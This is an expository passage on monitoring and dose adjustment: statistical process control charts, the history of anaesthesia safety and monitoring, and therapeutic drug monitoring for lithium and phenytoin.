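The two newer charts detect a one-sigma shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and give fewer false alarms. They also suit gradual drift, which starts as a small shift. They are slightly slower to detect large shifts, so many engineers run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart side by side.

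After a repair, an engineer may want a more sensitive chart in case the repair didn't work. Starting the CUSUM at 2.5 instead of 0 cuts the average time to find a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more common, at one in 430 readings.

### Planned changes and forbidden ones

An engineer who only watches a control chart learns something when the process happens to change. In 1957 the British statistician George Box proposed evolutionary operation, in which the plant makes small planned changes while still producing goods for sale. He argued that a plant should produce both a product and information about how to improve the process.

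In the usual scheme, operators vary two settings, such as temperature and reaction time. In each cycle, they run one batch at the normal settings and one at each of the four combinations of slightly higher and slightly lower settings. The changes are too small to spoil a batch, but their effects are also too small to detect in one cycle, so the operators repeat it. As an invented example, suppose that yield varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and that the higher temperature adds 1 point. After *n* cycles, the standard error of the estimated effect is 2/√*n*, so it takes 16 cycles, or 80 batches, to reduce it to 0.5, half the size of the effect. The operators then move the normal settings in the better direction and start again.

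Operators can use the method without knowing the chemistry, but yield must change smoothly as they adjust the settings. Small steps will not reveal a sudden drop just beyond the settings they have tried. Similarly, the wing's damping in Lind's experiment gave no early sign of flutter. Chemical manufacturers published accounts of higher yields and lower costs from the method, but we cannot tell from these accounts how many plants tried it and gained nothing.

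The chip maker Intel had a rule it called Copy Exactly. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers do not always know which details matter. When Intel moved a process from the plant that developed it to a new factory, the new factory copied everything that might affect the result, including equipment, settings, materials and procedures. Engineers who wanted to change something had to get approval first, and an approved change applied to all the factories.

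Chris McDonald of Intel reported in 1998 that factories following the rule matched the development plant's yield from early on, whereas some earlier transfers had started with lower yields. This is the company's own account, and Intel was improving its equipment over the same years, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement. A factory that copies everything also copies the faults, and improvements have to wait for approval. But engineers can follow the rule without knowing which details matter, and it makes later changes in the output easier to trace.

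### The dispute over the assumptions

The figures of 370 and 44 assume that readings are normally distributed and independent of one another. Statisticians have long disagreed about how much these assumptions matter. In 1935 the British Standards Institution adopted Shewhart's charts but replaced his three-sigma limits with limits that a stable process would cross by chance one time in a thousand on each side. Shewhart kept three-sigma limits, partly because anyone can calculate them without knowing the distribution. Quality Digest still defends them, saying they are not strictly based on probability and work for data with many kinds of distribution.

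Skewed data raise the number of false alarms. NIST gives the example of a defect count that averages 0.8 per sample and follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. The upper three-sigma limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8 = 3.48, so a sample with four or more defects exceeds it. A stable process produces such a sample with probability 0.009, nine times the British standard's figure.

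Readings that resemble their neighbours cause more trouble, and they are common in chemical plants, where a tank's contents change slowly. If the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.5, the gaps between neighbours are too small, and the method used for the school bus, which relies on those gaps, underestimates the standard deviation by 29%. Limits meant to be at three sigma are then at 2.1 sigma, and a stable process crosses them about once in 30 readings.

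Some writers have treated a control chart as a statistical test repeated at every point, but W. Edwards Deming, who taught Shewhart's methods in Japan, and his followers rejected this view. William Woodall, an American statistician, reviewed the dispute in *Controversies and Contradictions in Statistical Process Control* (2000) and thought much of it came from confusing two uses of the chart. When engineers first chart past data, they are exploring, because they do not yet know what a stable process looks like. Once they have fixed the control limits and are monitoring new readings, the procedure closely resembles a repeated test.

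He also defended mathematical models of how charts perform. An engineer can draw a chart without assuming a distribution, but needs a model to compare how quickly two charts detect a shift or how often they raise false alarms. Shewhart suggested also looking for runs of seven or more points on the same side of the centre line, and Western Electric later published several such rules. In 1987, Champ and Woodall used a model to calculate that adding the company's four standard rules to the three-sigma limits reduces the average time between false alarms from 370 points to about 90. Operators who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore the chart, so a more sensitive chart can lead them to miss real shifts.

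### What a chart cannot show

A process can be stable and still make many products that fail a customer's specification, because control limits are based on the process's own output. After the factory in the coil example removed the samples it had explained, the average resistance was 20.9 ohms and the standard deviation of a single coil was about 1.4. If a customer wanted coils between 19 and 23 ohms, about 16% would fail even if every sample stayed within the control limits. The engineers would have no disruption to find and would have to change the process itself.

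A chart can also detect drift only in the quantity it tracks. A chart of the coils' resistance would not show that their insulation had begun to crack. Similarly, a medical algorithm's outputs can stay steady while its accuracy declines. Charting a related quantity that is easier to measure helps only while the relationship holds.

The limits also depend on a long, stable baseline. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recommends at least 25 samples of four or five readings each, and more if some samples turn out to have assignable causes. If an engineer underestimates the baseline standard deviation by 10%, false alarms occur about once in 144 points instead of once in 370. An overestimate of 10% reduces them to about one in 1,000, but real shifts then take longer to detect.

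Any deliberate change to the process can make the old baseline useless. A new baseline takes five weeks to collect at one sample per working day, so a factory that changed its recipe every month would never finish one.

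## General anaesthesia: dosing to effect and continuous monitoring

An anaesthetist has only minutes to find the right dose for a patient. Age, weight, illness and other medicines all change how much a patient needs (Ye and Bronstein, *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesiology Drug Administration*, 2025). Anaesthetists therefore start with an estimate and adjust it according to the patient's response, a process called titration. They also monitor the patient's breathing and circulation throughout, so that they can correct a mistake before it does lasting harm.

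### What researchers know about the mechanism

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. None of them could explain how it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the more easily a substance dissolves in oil, the less of it they needed to anaesthetise a tadpole. The rule holds for later drugs too. Halothane, a vapour introduced in 1956, is about 160 times as soluble in oil as nitrous oxide and about 140 times as potent. Many scientists concluded that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells.

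In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb weakened the theory that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fats of cell membranes. They showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, at roughly the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Researchers have since concentrated on proteins. Propofol, the usual drug for inducing anaesthesia, strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal, and mice with one altered amino acid in a GABA receptor are much less sensitive to it. Ketamine mainly blocks receptors for an excitatory signal instead. Researchers still disagree about how these effects on single cells produce unconsciousness, and they cannot calculate from the receptors how much propofol a frail patient will need.

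### From measured vapour to a standard dose

In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old girl from near Newcastle, died within two minutes of the start of an operation under chloroform. Her doctor had no monitor except perhaps a finger on her pulse, according to the newsletter of the American Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999).

John Snow, a London doctor, thought that doctors were giving anaesthetics too fast and at unknown strengths. Air saturated with ether is about 38% ether at 10°C and 58% at 20°C, so the same inhaler could deliver half as much again in a warm room as in a cold one. In 1847 Snow published a table of these strengths and designed an inhaler that stood in a bath of water at a known temperature. He recommended about 5% for chloroform, but air saturated with it at 20°C contains about 21%, so a soaked handkerchief held close to the face could deliver far more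 than that.

Snow may have been only partly right about the deaths. Richardson's 1895 article *Administration of Anæsthetics* counted 48 recorded deaths under anaesthesia in the past year. Of these, 42 involved pure chloroform, and 37 happened before the operation had begun. Deaths at that stage are consistent with a rapid overdose. But in 1911 the British doctor Goodman Levy showed in cats that light chloroform anaesthesia could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, and a gentle start gives little protection against that.

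Doctors could also avoid the danger by choosing another drug, and some hospitals kept the records needed to compare them. From 1875 to 1890, St Bartholomew's Hospital in London had 13 deaths in 19,526 administrations of chloroform (about one in 1,500) and 4 in 21,332 administrations of ether (about one in 5,300), according to *Ether v. Chloroform* (1902). A German survey for 1893, the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia*, attributed 17 of 20 deaths to chloroform, which doctors had used in 63% of cases. Both comparisons favour ether, though they are imperfect because doctors may have given the two drugs to different kinds of patient.

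Ether also gave better warning of an overdose. The American anaesthetist Arthur Guedel, who had trained inexperienced staff in France during the First World War, published a chart of ether's visible effects in 1920.

| Stage | What the anaesthetist sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Analgesia | The patient is awake but feels less pain |
| 2. Excitement | The patient is unconscious, may struggle, and breathes irregularly |
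| 3. Surgical anaesthesia | Breathing becomes regular and the eyes stop moving; later the chest muscles weaken until only the diaphragm works |
| 4. Overdose | Breathing stops, and then the heart |

The signs of deepening anaesthesia appear in a predictable order, and breathing weakens visibly before it stops. These signs were easy to follow with ether because blood absorbs so much of it that the level in the brain rises slowly.

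In 1942 anaesthetists in Montreal began giving curare, which paralyses the muscles so that surgeons can work more easily. Curare also removed most of Guedel's signs, because a paralysed patient lies still and cannot breathe whether or not she is asleep. In a British and Irish audit published in 2014, about one in 8,000 patients given a paralysing drug reported being aware during the operation, compared with about one in 136,000 patients not given one.

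In the 1960s Edmond Eger and his colleagues in San Francisco introduced a standard measure of anaesthetic dose, the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. It is the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon makes the first cut. To measure it, researchers hold the concentration steady for about 15 minutes, so that the brain and lungs reach the same level, and watch whether the patient moves at the incision. They raise the concentration for the next patient if the patient moved and lower it if not. The MAC is about 0.75% for halothane, 2% for sevoflurane and 6% for desflurane.

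At about 1.3 times the MAC, 95% of patients stay still. In dogs, breathing stops at roughly two to three times the MAC, so a working dose is about half the dose that stops breathing. This margin is much smaller than a boiler's safety factor of 5, but anaesthetists can accept it because they can breathe for a patient by squeezing air into the lungs.

The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) measures immobility, not unconsciousness. In 1993 researchers found that rats needed about the same dose to keep them still after their forebrains were removed, so the drugs must suppress this movement mostly in the spinal cord. MAC is still useful because most patients lose awareness at less than half of it.

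### Why titration works

*Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) describes automatic control as a loop in which a sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator corrects the difference, as a thermostat does by turning on the heating. In an operating theatre, the anaesthetist usually acts as the controller, using the patient's responses as readings and a syringe or vaporiser as the actuator.

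Dosing to effect works well only if the drug acts quickly. Suppose a patient needs 10 units of a drug and an anaesthetist gives one unit a minute until the patient stops responding. The patient receives about 11 units if each takes one minute to act, but about 20 if each takes ten minutes, because the anaesthetist keeps dosing until the tenth unit takes effect. The excess is the rate of dosing multiplied by the delay, so a slow-acting drug must be given slowly. Propofol acts in less than a minute. Lithium has no such quick, visible effect, so doctors adjust its dose by blood level instead.

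A drug that wears off quickly limits how long a mistake lasts. Patients usually wake within five to ten minutes of a single dose of propofol, as the drug moves out of the brain into other tissues. But a patient who stops breathing can suffer brain damage sooner than that, so the method also requires someone in the room who is trained to take over the breathing.

Automated systems can make some of the dose adjustments. Wingert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which these systems increased the share of time patients spent at the intended depth of anaesthesia by 17.4%. Most of the systems relied on the bispectral index, a number calculated from brain waves. Keeping that number steady does not necessarily help the patient, and hospitals have been slow to adopt the systems partly because there is no convincing evidence that they improve outcomes.

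### What the monitors detect

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on whether it carries oxygen, and the device uses the part of the signal that varies with the pulse to estimate how much oxygen the arteries are carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled air, and detects almost none if the breathing tube is in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Anaesthetists had often checked the tube by watching the chest and listening to the lungs, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) described measuring carbon dioxide as more reliable.

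When an anaesthetised patient stops breathing, the time available to restore the oxygen supply depends on how much oxygen is in the lungs. An adult's lungs hold roughly 2.5 litres of gas after a normal breath out, and the body uses about 0.25 litres of oxygen a minute. If the patient has been breathing air, the lungs hold about 0.35 litres of oxygen, enough for little more than a minute. If the patient has first breathed pure oxygen, the lungs hold about 2.2 litres, enough for nearly nine minutes, though a very obese patient, whose lungs hold less gas, may have only about three.

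A capnograph shows within seconds that breathing has stopped, while an oximeter can read close to 100% until the lungs have nearly run out of oxygen. The patient's blood oxygen may then fall to a dangerous level within a minute or two. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues note in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (2014) that doctors cannot predict the oxygen level at which a particular patient's brain or heart will be harmed.

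A monitor is useful only if somebody notices its signal. In *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring*, Gravenstein (1986) recalled critics' stories in which somebody secretly clamped the tube of a stethoscope taped to the patient's chest, and the anaesthetist did not notice that the heart sounds had stopped. Electronic alarms can fail for a similar reason. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that, in a study of several intensive care units, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

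### Counting the deaths

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed all 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death in every 1,560 anaesthetics to the anaesthesia itself. They estimated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many Americans as polio did in 1952.

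Beecher and Todd's most disputed finding was that patients who received curare or similar drugs died from anaesthesia about six times as often as other patients. They suspected that the drugs were toxic. Sixteen doctors criticised the study in *Critique of "A Study of the Deaths Associated with Anesthesia and Surgery"* (Abajian, Arrowood and colleagues, 1955). A more likely explanation is that many anaesthetists had not yet learned to support a paralysed patient's breathing for long enough.

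*The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, 1960) examined 1,024 deaths after surgery in Baltimore between 1953 and 1959. It estimated the death rate associated with anaesthesia at 4 per 10,000 operations. Errors in preparing the patient or choosing the drug accounted for about a quarter of these deaths, and faulty management of the anaesthetic for more than half. Better training could have prevented many of these deaths without any new device.

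### The Harvard standards

In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of the malpractice payments. Harvard responded with compulsory monitoring rules in 1985 and published them the following year. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, describes how the Harvard rules became the model for the national rules that the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted in October 1986. He led the Harvard committee and was secretary of the national one.

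The Harvard rules required anaesthetists to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, display the heart's electrical signal continuously, and monitor breathing and circulation throughout. They also required ventilators to have an alarm that sounded if a tube came loose. The first ASA standard required a qualified person to stay in the room for the whole anaesthetic, because some practitioners in the 1980s still left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. Neither set of rules initially required a pulse oximeter. Until 1989, the ASA only encouraged its use, partly because many hospitals did not have one.

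There was little evidence for these rules at first. Gravenstein warned in 1986 that anaesthetists would "search in vain for scientific evidence" that any particular set of rules helped the average patient. Eichhorn later reviewed about a million anaesthetics given in Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988 and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Only one happened after the rules took effect. If the rules made no difference and the anaesthetics were spread evenly over those years, the chance of one or none of the 11 accidents happening after the rules took effect was still roughly one in six.

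Malpractice insurance premiums provide indirect support. Eichhorn reports that premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991, which he attributes to fewer and less severe accidents. But changes in the law or the insurance market can also lower premiums.

For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 malpractice claims and judged that extra monitors could have prevented more than half of the deaths and cases of brain damage. The reviewers knew that each case had ended badly, and they had no comparison group of patients whom the same monitors had failed to help.

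### The Danish trial

A Danish trial randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter in the operating theatre and recovery room. Staff diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with oximeters and 0.4% of those without. The patients with oximeters also received more extra oxygen and more naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing.

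The extra diagnoses and treatment made no clear difference to how patients fared. Pedersen and colleagues report that 10% of the oximeter group and 9.4% of the others had at least one complication after surgery, and that 1.1% and 1.0% died in hospital. Anaesthesia may have contributed to three deaths in the first group and four in the second. Doctors saw signs that the heart was short of blood in fewer patients with oximeters (12, compared with 26 without), but the researchers compared many outcomes, and one difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

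The figures of 7.9% and 0.4% mostly reflect how much low oxygen goes unnoticed without an oximeter, so they cannot be used to judge whether the device prevents it. A smaller trial by the same group put oximeters on every patient but hid the control patients' readings from the staff. Low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times less common among patients whose readings the staff could see, so the oximeter did help prevent it. However, short spells of moderately low oxygen may do little harm in patients who are already receiving good care.

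The large trial could probably have detected a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, but it was far too small to detect a change in deaths caused by anaesthesia. If such deaths occur at a rate *p*₁ and monitoring lowers the rate to *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is approximately:

*n* = 7.84 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

None of the randomised trials of pulse oximetry was large enough to measure an effect on deaths, as *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* confirms. Detecting a fall from 50 to 25 deaths per million would require about 940,000 patients in each group. Most hospitals in rich countries now consider it unthinkable to operate without an oximeter, so a larger trial is unlikely there.

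Patients at higher risk may benefit more. In a trial of 1,219 patients recovering from heart and chest surgery, 8 of the 589 with continuous oximetry returned to intensive care with lung problems, compared with 27 of the other 630. However, 14 patients in each group died. In Africa, where deaths after surgery are more than twice the global average, hospitals with oximeters responded earlier to falling oxygen, according to *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems*. The studies behind this finding were observational, and hospitals that could afford oximeters may have been better in other ways too.

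### Why deaths fell

*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million general anaesthetics.

| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by anaesthesia alone | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| The same, more developed countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
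| The same, less developed countries | no data | 101 | 141 |
| Partly caused by anaesthesia | 650 | 323 | 143 |
| From any cause around the operation | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 |

The fall is unlikely to reflect healthier patients, because surgical patients were increasingly ill. On these figures, 94% of the fall in deaths caused by anaesthesia alone had happened by the 1970s and 1980s, and the monitoring standards arrived only in the mid-1980s. Monitors can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

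That conclusion depends on an uncertain figure for the middle period. APSF's *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased* cites evidence that the rate was still 1 or 2 deaths per 10,000 in the mid-1980s, two to four times the pooled figure. If so, much more of the fall came after monitors became common. Deaths that anaesthesia only partly caused also more than halved between the second period and the third, which makes it more plausible that monitors helped.

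Newer drugs probably helped, though perhaps less than one might expect. Halothane, the most important new anaesthetic of the 1950s, does not burn, unlike ether, but doctors began to report fatal liver damage after its use. The American government's National Halothane Study examined about 850,000 anaesthetics given from 1959 to 1962. It found that such damage was rare, at about one case in 10,000, and that halothane's overall death rate was no higher than that of other anaesthetics. The National Academies' report on the study argued that doctors should judge an anaesthetic by total deaths as well as by any one disorder. Judged by total deaths, halothane had not made surgery much safer.

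Training and staffing are a more likely explanation for the early fall, since so many of the deaths in Baltimore came from errors. The evidence is indirect, however, because no one has compared hospitals that differed only in training. The figures for less developed countries do not separate the explanations either, because many of those countries lacked monitors, newer drugs and trained staff.

Surgical checklists came too late to explain most of the fall in deaths from anaesthesia. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using the World Health Organization's checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the death rate within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

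Estimates of the current risk of death from anaesthesia depend on what researchers count. *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes* gives about one death in 100,000 cases, and an American population study for 1999 to 2005 found about 8 per million surgical patients discharged from hospital. A British audit counted 5.4 deaths per million general anaesthetics from airway problems alone, but the true figure may be four times higher because some hospitals did not report every case.

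### Harm that appears later

Anaesthetists can adjust a dose only in response to effects that appear while they are watching. In 1955, more than a century after Morton's demonstration, the British doctor P. D. Bedford drew attention to elderly patients whose mental abilities had declined after surgery. An international study in 1998 found impaired memory and thinking in 25.8% of elderly patients a week after an operation and in 9.9% after three months. Among people of similar age who had not had surgery, the figure was about 3%. Low oxygen during or after the operation was not a significant risk factor, so oximeter readings would not have predicted the impairment.

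The drugs may not cause these problems. In a later trial, elderly patients who had only part of the body numbed were about as likely to have them after three months as those who had a general anaesthetic. Inflammation from the surgery, or the illness that made it necessary, could explain both results.

Concern about anaesthesia in young children began with animal studies. In 2003 researchers reported that several hours of anaesthesia killed brain cells in infant rats and left them with lasting learning problems. In 2016 the FDA warned that long or repeated anaesthesia might affect brain development in children under three. A trial published in 2019 compared infants who had hernia repairs under general anaesthesia, usually for just under an hour, with infants who had the same operation awake with the lower body numbed. At age five the two groups had similar intelligence scores. The trial did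 not test the long or repeated anaesthesia that the FDA had warned about.

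## Lithium: dosing by blood level

Lithium, given as a simple salt, treats bipolar disorder, an illness that causes periods of mania (abnormally raised mood and activity) and depression. Doctors mainly prescribe it to prevent new episodes, so it may take months or years to tell whether a dose is working. This gives them little to observe when setting the dose, whereas an anaesthetist can adjust a dose by watching the patient. Lithium is also a narrow-margin drug, meaning that its effective dose is close to its harmful dose. Doctors therefore measure the lithium level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose to keep that level within a set range, a practice called therapeutic drug monitoring.

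### From Cade's guinea pigs to blood levels

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium had relieved mania in ten patients. He had reached the drug through a mistaken theory, as Fountoulakis (2025) recounts in *The Rise of a Legend*. Cade believed that manic patients produced too much of some toxic substance, and he injected their urine into guinea pigs to look for it. One of his experiments needed uric acid, which hardly dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. He later found that lithium salts made the animals lethargic, and he took this for a calming effect. They were probably showing early signs of poisoning. They may also have been in pain, since lithium injected into the abdomen causes ulcers there, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*

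Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave his patients doses based on those that nineteenth-century doctors had used against uric acid. All ten improved, and five went home. The first patient, known as W.B., had been in hospital with mania for five years. He left, stopped taking lithium and relapsed. For much of the next two years, he was manic when he was off the drug and nauseated when he took it. Cade withdrew it in March 1950 and restarted it in May, and W.B. died that month after three seizures. Cade recorded lithium poisoning as the cause, gave up the drug and discouraged others from using it. He had no way to measure lithium in the blood, so he could not easily tell an ordinary side effect from the start of poisoning.

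Lithium was also poisoning people in the United States. Heart patients on low-salt diets were using lithium chloride in place of table salt because it tastes salty. Their diets made it more dangerous, because the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium. In 1950, the doctor J. H. Talbott published a study of how the poisoning related to the level of lithium in the blood.

In Melbourne, the physiologist Edward Trautner and the psychiatrist Charles Noack used Talbott's findings. A colleague had raised the money for a flame photometer, which burns a sample and measures the light each element gives off. Trautner and Noack began with Cade's doses, measured blood levels, and cut the dose or paused treatment when symptoms of poisoning appeared. In 1951 they reported on about 100 patients, none of whom died or suffered serious poisoning.

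Cade had lost one patient in ten, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But Noack and Trautner also watched for symptoms more closely than Cade had, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from measuring blood levels and how much from closer observation. The average level was about 1.0 mmol/L (millimoles per litre, a measure of lithium concentration in the blood), and one patient reached 2.1 without signs of poisoning.

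The Danish doctor Mogens Schou ran the first controlled trial of lithium in mania and published it in 1954. According to the review *Lithium*, he kept raising doses after the mania resolved, until patients had diarrhoea, nausea or tremor. When he lowered the doses, the side effects went away and the benefit remained. The small gap between the effective dose and the dose that caused side effects gave lithium its reputation as a narrow-margin drug. Like Noack and Trautner, Schou found only a loose relationship between blood level and signs of poisoning.

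In 1958 a better photometer made measurements of lithium in the blood more precise. Schou and his colleague Poul Baastrup then studied whether lithium prevented new episodes, but critics in London called the idea a myth because the early studies had no proper control group. A double-blind trial settled much of the argument in 1970, the year the FDA approved lithium for mania. *Lithium Treatment Over the Lifespan in Bipolar Disorders* cites a later review of trials in which 36% of patients relapsed within a year on lithium, compared with 61% on placebo.

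Blood levels are comparable only if every sample is drawn at the same point after a dose, because the level peaks within hours and then falls. In the 1970s the Danish researcher A. Amdisen, who had worked on the 1970 trial, promoted 12 hours after the last dose as the standard sampling time.

### What doctors know and do not know

Researchers still do not know how lithium steadies mood. *Minimizing negative outcomes associated with potentially harmful lithium levels* (Tillery, 2015) lists effects on potassium channels and on the brain's chemical signals, and other researchers have focused on the enzyme GSK-3. Doctors cannot use any of these effects to calculate the right blood level for a patient.

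Doctors know much more about how lithium enters and leaves the body than about how it prevents mania. The kidneys remove almost all of it, at a rate proportional to the amount in the blood. That is enough to predict how changing the dose will change the blood level, but not to determine which level will prevent mania.

### How doctors chose the range

Manufacturers recommend a blood level of 0.6 to 1.2 mmol/L, according to Chehovich, Demler and colleagues, who add that coma or death has occurred at levels as low as 2 mmol/L. Many guidelines now prefer a narrower range of 0.6 to 0.8 mmol/L for long-term treatment. The harmful level is only about twice the effective one, and patients take lithium at home, where nobody can step in as an anaesthetist would.

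The evidence for either range is weaker than its wide use suggests. Nolen, Licht and colleagues (2019), in *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment*, searched for trials that randomly assigned patients in remission to different lithium levels, and found none that met all six of their criteria. Randomisation matters because doctors tend to raise the dose when a patient isn't responding, so in ordinary records the patients with the highest levels may be the ones doing worst, making high levels look ineffective.

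After loosening their criteria, the reviewers found seven trials. Four favoured higher levels and three found no significant difference. The trial that met the most criteria, published by Gelenberg and colleagues in 1989, assigned 94 patients to levels of 0.4–0.6 or 0.8–1.0. The higher-level group had fewer new episodes but more side effects. However, patients in the lower-level group had previously been stable at 0.6 to 1.0, and some had their dose cut abruptly, which can itself cause a relapse.

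Another comparison came about by accident. In a trial of the drug quetiapine, an automatic system should have prompted doctors to adjust lithium doses, but it apparently failed, and 137 patients stayed below the intended minimum of 0.6. Nolen and a colleague later compared patients at each level with those on placebo:

| Lithium level (mmol/L) | Rate of new episodes relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
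|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.42–1.03 |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.67–1.63 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.23–0.52 |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.14–0.42 |
| 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.21–1.22 |

Lithium shows a clear benefit from a blood level of 0.6 mmol/L. The data show no further gain above 1.0, though the confidence interval for the highest levels is too wide to rule one out. Patients were not randomly assigned to these levels, so those with low levels may have differed in other ways, such as by skipping tablets. An older study found a lower threshold. Over a year, 8 of 13 patients kept below 0.4 had a recurrence, compared with 4 of 27 at 0.40–0.59 and 5 of 28 at 0.60–1.00.

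To fill the gaps, the reviewers surveyed 50 lithium specialists, and 33 replied. Nearly all agreed on 0.6 to 0.8 as the standard for adults, with 0.4 to 0.6 for patients who respond well but tolerate the drug badly and 0.8 to 1.0 for those who respond poorly but tolerate it well. Almost all agreed that there is a level doctors should never exceed, but some set it at 1.0 and others at 1.2.

### The procedure, step by step

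1. Before treatment, the doctor tests the patient's kidneys and thyroid and records their weight.
2. The patient starts on a low dose, especially if they are elderly or have weak kidneys.
3. The doctor waits for steady state, the point at which the body removes as much lithium each day as the patient takes in. Half of the lithium leaves in about 24 hours, so the level reaches about 97% of its final value after five days. After only one day it is at about half, and a dose that will end at 1.2 could look like a safe 0.6.
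4. A nurse takes blood 12 hours after the evening dose, before the morning tablet.
5. The doctor adjusts the dose in proportion. If 900 mg a day gives a level of 0.6, then 1,200 mg, a third more, should give 0.8.
6. They repeat the test about a week after each change until the level is stable.
7. After that, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, recommends a test every three months for the first year. Patients under 65 whose circumstances haven't changed can then move to every six months. The kidney and thyroid tests continue every six months.

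The later checks are needed because the level can rise while the dose stays the same. NICE's *Bipolar, schizophrenia and other psychoses* lists illness, declining kidney function, and some common painkillers and blood-pressure tablets as causes. If a patient's kidneys remove lithium at half the usual rate, the same dose eventually gives twice the level. Lithium can itself damage the kidneys, so a high level may lead to a still higher one. Thyroid disease needs its own test because the extra risk from lithium is unrelated to dose, according to *Standards of lithium monitoring in mental health trusts in the UK* (Collins, Barnes and colleagues, 2010).

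A normal blood level does not rule out harm. Tillery cites a review in which a quarter of cases of lithium nerve damage occurred at levels of 1.2 or below. Nolen and colleagues warn that young men with very efficient kidneys may have a low level 12 hours after a dose even though it was high earlier in the day. Raising the dose to bring that reading into range may poison them.

### Phenytoin and saturation

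Adjusting the dose in proportion works for lithium but can be dangerous with phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The liver enzymes that break phenytoin down become saturated at ordinary doses, so they cannot keep pace as the level rises. At steady state, the daily dose *D* and the blood level *C* are related by:

*D* = *V*max × *C* / (*K*m + *C*), which gives *C* = *K*m × *D* / (*V*max − *D*)

*V*max is the most the liver can break down in a day, and *K*m is the blood level at which it works at half that rate. Suppose a patient has a *V*max of 500 mg a day and a *K*m of 4 mg/L. The usual target is 10 to 20 mg/L.

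| Daily dose | Level at steady state | If the level were proportional to dose |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mg | 6 mg/L | 6 mg/L |
| 400 mg | 16 mg/L | 8 mg/L |
| 450 mg | 36 mg/L | 9 mg/L |

The first increase raises the dose by a third and takes the patient from too little drug to the upper part of the target range. The second increase is half as large but more than doubles the level, enough to cause unsteadiness and slurred speech. Only doses between about 360 and 420 mg keep this patient within the target range. At 500 mg or more, the level never reaches a steady state and keeps rising for as long as the patient takes the drug.

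Waiting a week is not enough either. If phenytoin spreads through the equivalent of 45 litres, a typical volume for an adult, the level six days after the increase to 450 mg is only about 21 mg/L. A doctor might take this as the final level, although it is still rising towards 36 mg/L.

The safe dose also differs between people. *Update on the Genetic Polymorphisms of Drug-Metabolizing Enzymes in Antiepileptic Drug Therapy* reports that patients with one defective copy of the gene for the main enzyme needed a dose about 13% lower, and those with two needed 30% less. In the example, a *V*max 10% lower would double the level at 400 mg, from 16 to 32 mg/L. Equal dose increases are therefore safe only while the blood level rises in proportion to the dose. Doctors who know that phenytoin saturates the enzyme make smaller changes as the level approaches the upper limit and wait longer before measuring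 it.

### Does measuring the level help patients?

Doctors measure blood levels of many drugs whose effective dose is close to the toxic dose, but few trials have tested whether this improves outcomes. The lithium trials compared one target level with another and had no unmonitored group.

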